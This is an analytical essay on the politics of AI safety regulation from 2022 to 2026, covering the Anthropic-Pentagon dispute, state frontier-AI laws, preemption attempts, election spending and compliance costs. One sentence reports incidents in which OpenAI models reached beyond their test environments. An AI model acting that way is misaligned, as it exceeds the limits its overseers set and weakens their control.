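Anthropic supported export controls but still came into serious conflict with the Defense Department in 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a private supplier should not decide how the military used technology it had bought.

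On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Military contractors were supposed to cut commercial ties with the company. The order also put at risk a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

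Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism of the government. She noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, which made little sense if he thought the technology was dangerous. Officials were still discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her decision at length.

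On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security work. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling let the Pentagon keep its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work but did not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

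The two decisions concerned different laws, and the appeals judges said a designation did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part, so the decisions conflict less than they appear to. Together they show how much power the state has over a partner that depends on it for business. Unlike churches, which could not stop bootleggers from selling to their other customers, the Pentagon could put pressure on every contractor that used Claude.

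The dispute also shows where a security agency's aims can differ from those of safety advocates. Both may want to stop a hostile state from obtaining a powerful model, but safety advocates may also want limits on what their own government does with it. A defence official may see these limits as dangerous because the military could lose a capability when it needs it. An advocate who relies on security agencies to help pass a rule about foreign threats should not expect their help with one about domestic surveillance.

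### Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, a few days after AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton was the director of national intelligence and had previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Trump also named as members Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office and a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz.

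Trump said the group would coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This resembles Yandle and Smith's coordinated coalition, which political leaders assemble themselves. The group may not become such a coalition, since the government can consult religious and public-interest groups without giving them any influence over policy.

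Clayton's public statements suggested he would put American leadership first. In September, he called AI a "national security issue" and rejected calls for a pause because other countries would continue developing it, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). On 3 October, the day before Trump's announcement, he told the *Wall Street Journal*, "The risk of not being first is high." This resembles the reasoning Abiri criticises, although Clayton did not say that being first required the government to abandon safety rules.

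The group's charter included some work that safety advocates could support. The group was to review the risks of AI and how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend improvements. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group had 120 days to produce its assessment, which would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The charter called for stronger responses under existing authorities, so the group could recommend better incident reporting without asking Congress for a new safety law.

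## Who supported and who opposed each AI safety law

Critics such as Andreessen expect large AI companies to support strict safety rules because the rules would burden smaller competitors. Yandle's theory implies that a bill usually needs both moral and commercial supporters to become law. Researchers such as Wei and Birhane expect companies to fight binding rules, or to accept them only after legislators remove the costly parts.

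We can check these predictions against letters, testimony and campaign records from 2022 to 2026. The table gives positions on the final version of each measure, because several companies changed their minds as the text changed.

| Measure | Moral supporters | Commercial supporters | Commercial opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Digital-rights groups, AI safety organisations | Small European software firms that build on other companies' models | OpenAI, Google and Mistral sought lighter duties or exemptions | Became law in 2024 |
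| California SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety, former OpenAI researchers | Elon Musk; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, business groups | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Safety advocates, including the youth group Encode | Anthropic | Trade associations | Became law in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety advocates, AI researchers | OpenAI and Anthropic, after the governor's changes | Andreessen Horowitz, trade associations | Became law in 2025, in a weaker form |
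| Illinois SB 315 | Secure AI, an advocacy group | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet objected to the audits | Became law in July 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Legislators who wanted independent checks on AI companies | OpenAI | Business Software Alliance | Became law in September 2026 |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Free-market policy groups | Large technology firms and investors | Anthropic opposed the 2025 version | Senate rejected it 99–1 in 2025; no federal law by December 2026 |
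| White House accord | None signed | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | None prominent | Voluntary agreement, September 2026 |

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act began as a law about risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. Digital-rights groups and safety organisations supported these duties. An association of small European software companies also supported them, as its members wanted the model developers to do the expensive testing. These companies were bootleggers in Yandle's sense, but they hoped to gain from a rule that fell on larger firms.

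Model developers mostly asked for lighter regulation. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a document that Time magazine later published. Google wanted an exemption for open-source software. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties, and the French start-up Mistral lobbied against strict rules. An established American company and a European newcomer therefore both sought lighter rules, which the critics' account does not predict.

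The final EU AI Act kept binding duties but exempted many open-source models from some of them. In 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers could follow to show they were complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### What California and New York removed

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent disasters. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. The company said it supported the aim of safe development, but argued that national security and competition with China required federal rules. It warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California.

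Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. He was nearly right, because OpenAI's letter did object to state agencies enforcing rules about biological and nuclear threats but did not argue that the required safety plans were unworkable. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's position in a letter.

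Six days after OpenAI's letter, eight organisations asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) lists the signatories, which included the trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, the start-up group Engine, and the free-market think tanks R Street and TechFreedom. They argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate how companies develop it, and that the harms were "entirely theoretical". They also doubted that anyone could work out the "average market price" of computing power, a figure used to determine which models the bill covered. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote to Newsom. Wei and colleagues' interviewees would have expected this alliance between companies and sincere believers in economic freedom.

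But the industry was divided. Musk, who owns xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July and wrote in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. By then, legislators had dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for false statements, and had limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. They had also reduced a planned public computing service to a feasibility study, which the veto coalition complained about. OpenAI still opposed the amended bill.

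Newsom vetoed the bill because it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately accounting for whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI had objected on different grounds, so Newsom's explanation does not show that its letter persuaded him.

SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, is narrower than SB 1047. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 53 requires certain developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, annual outside audits and requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote.

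OpenAI now says that it "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but its position at the time was more ambiguous. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had joined the EU code or made a safety-testing agreement with the federal government. This would have made SB 53 cheaper for OpenAI to comply with, but the request was not an endorsement of the bill.

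New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without the endorsement of any leading developer. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained publicly about broad definitions and large fines for minor violations. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that replaced much of the text with wording based on SB 53. The changes also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

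Safety advocates twice got a strong bill through a state legislature with little commercial help. In one state the governor vetoed the bill, and in the other the governor rewrote it. Companies that lose in the legislature can still get what they want from a governor, who has to think about the state's economy and may have national ambitions.

The laws that survived also added less work for companies because companies were already doing much of what the laws required. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU code and other frameworks, and finds that they share basic elements such as assessing risks and publishing safety plans. A developer that had signed the EU code had already agreed to do much of this.

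### Illinois and California add audits

Illinois's SB 315 follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly audit by an outside organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

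TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations tend to oppose regulation even when prominent companies support it, and TechNet's position fits that pattern. An association may do this because most of its members dislike a rule, or because its members would rather not oppose the rule in their own names. We can't tell from TechNet's testimony which reason applied.

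SB 315 is stricter than SB 53, which contradicts the idea that companies accept only weaker and weaker bills. But it omits some of what SB 1047 would have required. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, pointed out that its auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. A developer could follow its plan and still release a dangerous model. He called the law "a huge step forward" but wanted outsiders to judge the risk itself.

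Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI also supported a more favourable bill in Illinois, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. The bill would have stopped applying if Congress passed an overlapping law. A company that supports audits while seeking protection from lawsuits may do so because audits are easier to plan for than legal damages.

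California's two auditing laws are milder than the Illinois one. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, although one lets a company use an audit to help defend itself against liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it thought a California-specific system would add to the differences between states.

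OpenAI announced its support on 9 September 2026, after both bills had passed the legislature. Newsom signed them the same day. The endorsement came too late to win any votes, and it probably made little difference to Newsom, who was about to sign anyway.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing independent assessors inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". Companies that accept a mild law may therefore still face stricter requirements later.

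### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI has consistently wanted federal rules to take priority. In March 2025, it offered the federal government voluntary cooperation, but by September 2026 it wanted Congress to pass mandatory national rules and was endorsing state laws in the meantime.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in a post on 9 September that the company had reconsidered some bills because of "the recent jump in capabilities" (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He mentioned its new model, Astra, and agents that could do research tasks that would take skilled people several days. OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which its models reached beyond their test environments. Those incidents gave it reason both to worry about safety and to repair its reputation.

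Capabilities do not fully explain the timing. In April, five months before that post, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer had already told an Illinois Senate committee that state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Three other things had changed since 2024:

- The bills cost less. OpenAI opposed a law that would have imposed a duty of care, and later supported laws based mainly on disclosure and audits.
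- Some regulation had become unavoidable. California and New York already had laws, so defeating another state's bill would no longer leave OpenAI unregulated.
- Similar state laws could become a national one. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism": states copy one another until Congress adopts their common rules.

In July, Lehane had asked states in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* to agree on safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, but warned them against "policy creep". He did not want them to carry out highly technical reviews or manage major national-security risks. By supporting matching state laws, OpenAI was therefore also arguing against stricter ones, although its September post said that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

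It is not yet clear how much OpenAI's national proposal would cost the company. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. A federal office and the companies it evaluates would later develop ways to measure the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could sincerely want mandatory rules and still hope to influence those definitions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the plan resembles European rules that Brussels had just agreed to scale back.

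### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the federal budget bill. Some supporters had principled reasons. Free-market groups have long argued that differing state laws discourage innovation, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute repeated the argument in 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Large technology firms had a commercial reason to want the ban.

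A bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition supported the proposed ban on state AI laws, but the ban failed badly. Its opponents included the left-wing senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon (Woolf, *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and two allied organisations collected more than 25,000 petitions against it in two weeks (MacKenzie, 2025, *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*). Anthropic also opposed it, and Amodei had publicly argued that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

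Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and adding exemptions, but the compromise collapsed. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had wanted the ban had little reason to vote for it once they knew it would lose.

A second attempt to attach preemption to unrelated legislation also failed. In December 2025, Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. It set up a task force to challenge them in court, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the department considered onerous. By spring 2026, Republican leaders hoped to combine preemption with popular bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's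 *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, published as a draft in June 2026, would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. It offered safety advocates more in return, because it would have required audits of the largest developers every six months. OpenAI called it "a productive step forward".

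The bargain failed to win over many of the people whose support it needed. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make the whole bill harmful as written.

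After the November elections, Trahan began rewriting a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Companies would still have to comply with stricter state laws, so the new version offers them much less than the original bargain did.

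### Churches and conservative groups

Some of the people who now support AI rules are religious, like the Baptists in the original coalition. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House to ask for caution. They hoped to see AI "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave human beings a special place that no machine should take. Joe Allen, a Christian writer who works with Bannon, considers the attempt to build superhuman AI blasphemous.

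Other conservatives are more concerned about children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, opposed the federal ban because it would have undone a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. She still wanted her state to regulate lightly.

In March 2026, several conservative organisations formed the Alliance for a Better Future. Its members include the Family Policy Alliance, the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, according to *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (Axios, 2026). The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) reports that the alliance's first video used testimony from parents whose children had come to harm after talking to chatbots.

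These groups have no obvious commercial partner. Their leaders say they are fighting the technology companies, and the groups do not sell anything that competes with AI. However, the alliance also speaks for "creators", some of whom would earn more if the law restricted AI companies' use of their work. A group with a budget of this size must have donors, some of whom could have business interests.

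The ministers and their allies did better than the Arkansas churches, which usually lost when liquor stores stayed out. One reason may be that the ministers had the support of state officials. The governors wanted to keep their power to make laws, and Cruz's ban would have reduced it. In a coalition, an official's interest in authority may take the place of a company's interest in profit, as it can for a national-security agency.

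### Election spending in 2026

In August 2025, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Woolf names Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the backers. One of the committees, Leading the Future, wanted a light national framework in place of state laws. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured stricter oversight.

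Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, part of that network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
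| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's winning rate of 85 per cent is a poor measure of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Several of its riskier candidates lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Leading the Future and an associated group spent more than $4.1 million on her, according to NDTV Profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the figure at $4.8 million.

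In New York's June primary, Leading the Future tried to stop Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. He lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. His defeat may have discouraged other legislators from regulating AI. It also angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million.

OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, but its president, Brockman, helped pay for the campaign against the law's author. He gave the money personally, so the company's statement can still be true, but his donations gave legislators reason to doubt it.

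Public First could point to the election of Wiener and Manny Rutinel, author of Colorado's AI law, to the House of Representatives, where both will be able to write federal bills. It had sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Neither network proved that it could decide a general election. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept reported in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

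The AI networks also spent much less than some individual donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, and Musk spent more than $445 million. Democrats still won control of both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, polls before the election had suggested that AI was not among voters' main concerns, and Democrats were benefiting from a strong national swing.

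Campaign spending may matter more for blocking laws than for passing them, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans. But donors cannot be sure that the candidates they back will side with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

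### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an assessment by an outside auditor, and oversight by a committee of independent directors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

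Companies that had disagreed about nearly every earlier measure all signed the accord. Meta had refused to sign the European code, and Nvidia had quarrelled with Anthropic over chip sales. Brockman signed for OpenAI less than three weeks after the company asked for mandatory rules. The accord places little burden on the companies, since each can choose its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

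No safety organisation signed the accord, so it was not a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition in the ordinary sense. Trump provided the public justification himself. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord could therefore become the first draft of a law, or a reason for Congress to wait. If the companies later oppose a bill that only makes these promises enforceable, the researchers who distrust voluntary commitments will have a strong example to cite.

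### Which predictions fit

The large companies did not all take the same side on any binding American law in the table. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. By 2026, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in supporting the Illinois law, but TechNet had not. The critics are right that some large developers now support rules that other parts of the industry dislike. But if strict rules protect large developers, the critics have more trouble explaining why most of them opposed SB 1047, the strictest of these bills.

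The view that companies mostly weaken rules fits the period up to 2025 well. California removed the duty of care, New York cut its fines, and OpenAI viewed both laws more favorably afterwards. The view fits Illinois less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported a bill stricter than the laws they already had to obey. Neither company supported a law that let a regulator stop the release of a model.

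None of the AI safety laws in the table passed over united industry opposition. The closest example is SB 947, a California law outside frontier safety that prevents employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Unions sponsored it and California's Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). But the opponents were mainly employers who use such software, and the unions were defending their members' jobs as well as a principle. SB 947 therefore shows that a law can pass without business support, but not that one can pass on moral support alone.

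People acting on moral grounds had the most success when they tried to block a measure. Campaigners, churchgoers and state officials defeated the 2025 ban with little help from companies other than Anthropic. A bill by House members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would let federal regulators restrict or shut down a dangerous AI system, will test whether similar groups can pass a law. Lieu's office lists four AI safety groups among the bill's supporters, including ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI.

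Yandle's prediction fits the results best, since every binding measure in the table that became law had some commercial support by then. This is limited evidence, though, because some of these laws might have passed without any company's help. Companies can see which bills are likely to pass and may endorse them to gain goodwill or a say in the details, as OpenAI did with SB 813 on the day Newsom signed it. The public letters don't show what legislators and governors would have done if the companies had stayed silent.

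## Whether the details of AI safety rules protect large incumbents

In 1999, Yandle listed clues that bootleggers had shaped a rule: required technologies, stricter terms for new producers, "grandfather" clauses that exempt existing producers, special reviews of newcomers and, sometimes, a limit on output.

Specification standards and reviews of newcomers can both keep competitors out. A specification standard tells companies which equipment to install, while a performance standard sets a result and lets them find the cheapest way to reach it. A company that already owns the required equipment, or holds the patent on it, will prefer a specification standard. Reviews of newcomers favour companies that have already passed. Yandle's example is US drug approval, where consumer groups that demand caution also help the companies whose drugs are already on sale.

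Stricter pollution rules for new plants can be a clue that the rules protect existing ones, but they can also make sense because it is often cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one.

### Four ways to design the rule

| Design | Who pays | Who is exempt | What happens to a growing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before development | Every applicant | Anyone below the trigger, wherever legislators set it | It needs approval before its next large training run |
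| Transparency duties (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Smaller frontier developers, from most duties | The full duties start the year after its revenue passes $500 million |
| Yearly audit (Illinois's SB 315) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, which hire their own auditors | Smaller frontier developers, from the audit | The audit duty starts 90 days after it qualifies |
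| Computing-power threshold (EU AI Act) | Any developer above the threshold, whatever its revenue | Developers below it, from the strictest duties | It must notify the European Commission and take on the strictest duties |

Altman proposed licensing to Congress in 2023, but none of the three state laws requires a licence. Licensing is the closest of the four designs to Yandle's special review of newcomers. How much it would protect incumbents depends on which models need a licence. A licence for models that can help someone build a biological weapon might affect only a few companies, while a licence for all general-purpose models would affect hundreds.

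The state laws have two levels of duty. Under *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's database, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and companies under common control had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety plan, follow it and summarise their risk assessments.

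Under SB 53, only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law but face no civil penalty for neglecting them, although employees can sue them for retaliating against whistleblowers.

New York uses the same two thresholds, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the first version of the law defined large developers by computing power, and that the governor's amendments replaced that measure with revenue. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could now train a model as powerful as anyone's and avoid the heavier duties. This gap weakens the law's protection but helps newcomers, which is the reverse of what critics such as Andreessen expect.

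A revenue threshold can discourage growth just below it. Suppose the extra duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue (both figures are invented). If the threshold is $500 million, a company that grows from there to $510 million earns another $2 million but spends $5 million, leaving it $3 million worse off than if it had not grown. It breaks even at $525 million. An AI company that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in a few weeks.

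Illinois copies the two levels and adds the audit. A large developer must also file a statement about its ownership and contacts before it develops or deploys a frontier model in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York requires a similar statement. The bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the agency no power to reject a developer that files a complete statement and pays its fee, though both states' requirements look a little like licences. Newcomers with little revenue don't have to file.

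The EU AI Act is harder on small companies. As adopted in 2024, it has no revenue test and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

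If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Reaching the European threshold, which is a tenth as high, would cost about $14 million, which a start-up might raise before it had any customers. As chips become cheaper, smaller companies will reach both thresholds unless governments raise them. The Commission can change the European threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but the legislature has to pass them.

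### Yandle's clues in the text

The state laws require a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including testing, cybersecurity and risks from its internal use of its models, but let it choose its own methods. In Yandle's terms, this is neither a specification standard nor a performance standard, because the laws require no particular technology and set no level of safety that the methods must achieve. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own plan, the laws can also encourage vague plans that promise little.

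One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". Large companies could gain if those practices came to include tests that they already run and their competitors can't afford. SB 53 asks developers only to describe their approach to best practices, but a regulator or auditor may more readily accept a familiar method than a new one.

The California legislature said openly that SB 53 built on what large companies already did. It found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety plans as an industry best practice, but that some did not report enough. Developers can also use a system card, which they commonly publish with a new model, as the transparency report SB 53 requires if it contains the required information. Incumbents therefore had less new work to do than a company starting from nothing.

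Publication also helps newcomers, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's, which go directly to regulators. A start-up in California can read its competitors' safety plans before writing its own. Companies may redact trade secrets, but the start-up can still copy the structure and many of the procedures for free.

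None of the three state laws sets stricter terms for new entrants, and all three are stricter for companies with high revenue. The EU, however, has a temporary grandfather clause that gives models on sale before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, while new ones had to comply from the start. An established company could keep selling an old model under easier terms for two years, but the benefit is small because developers replace their best models so often.

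SB 53 also creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to expand access to computing power. An incumbent protecting its market would be unlikely to request this, because the cluster would lower one of the highest barriers to entering the industry. But the group can start only if the state funds it, and the cluster might not be built even then.

### What compliance costs

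Most published cost estimates are for California rules that affect ordinary businesses. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, discusses the state's own figures. For rules on automated decisions, the state assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes, at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. The state based the hours partly on its own judgement, so these figures are rough.

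The state's totals are more useful for comparing types of rule. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S* quotes a state total of about $3.4 billion in the first year for a package of privacy and technology rules, including $2 billion for cybersecurity audits and $207 million for risk assessments. If AI safety rules follow the same pattern, Illinois's audits will cost developers much more than the plans and reports that California requires.

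Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, estimated that AB 1018, a proposed law on automated decisions, would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. He got the figures by asking four large language models. This is weak evidence because the models may share mistaken assumptions, and their estimates are not based on actual invoices from lawyers or auditors.

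Even so, his highest figure illustrates why exemptions matter. Six million dollars over ten years is $600,000 a year, which would be 0.12 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold but 6 per cent for one with revenue of $10 million. AB 1018 was so broad that California's water board warned it might cover Excel workbooks, so it could have affected many businesses as small as the second, which the frontier laws exempt.

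The remaining disadvantage falls on a company just above the threshold. A $5 million audit would take 1 per cent of its revenue, 20 times the share that a competitor with $10 billion in revenue would pay. This favours the larger company, but the audit would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

Fines are also flat, which mostly favours the largest companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois penalties match New York's: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $3 million in less than three hours. The EU can fine a developer 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That threatens a large company much more, but €15 million could in principle exceed a start-up's entire revenue.

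### Gains outside the main duties

Large companies may gain more from the secondary clauses of a law than they lose from its main duties.

**Fees.** In New York and Illinois, large developers pay the cost of administering the law, each according to its "pro rata" share. The Illinois bill doesn't specify how to calculate that share, a detail that would matter to bootleggers but that few Baptists would notice. Suppose the state spends $6 million and six large developers have combined revenue of $100 billion. A developer with $500 million in revenue would owe $1 million if they split the cost equally, but $30,000 if they split it in proportion to revenue.

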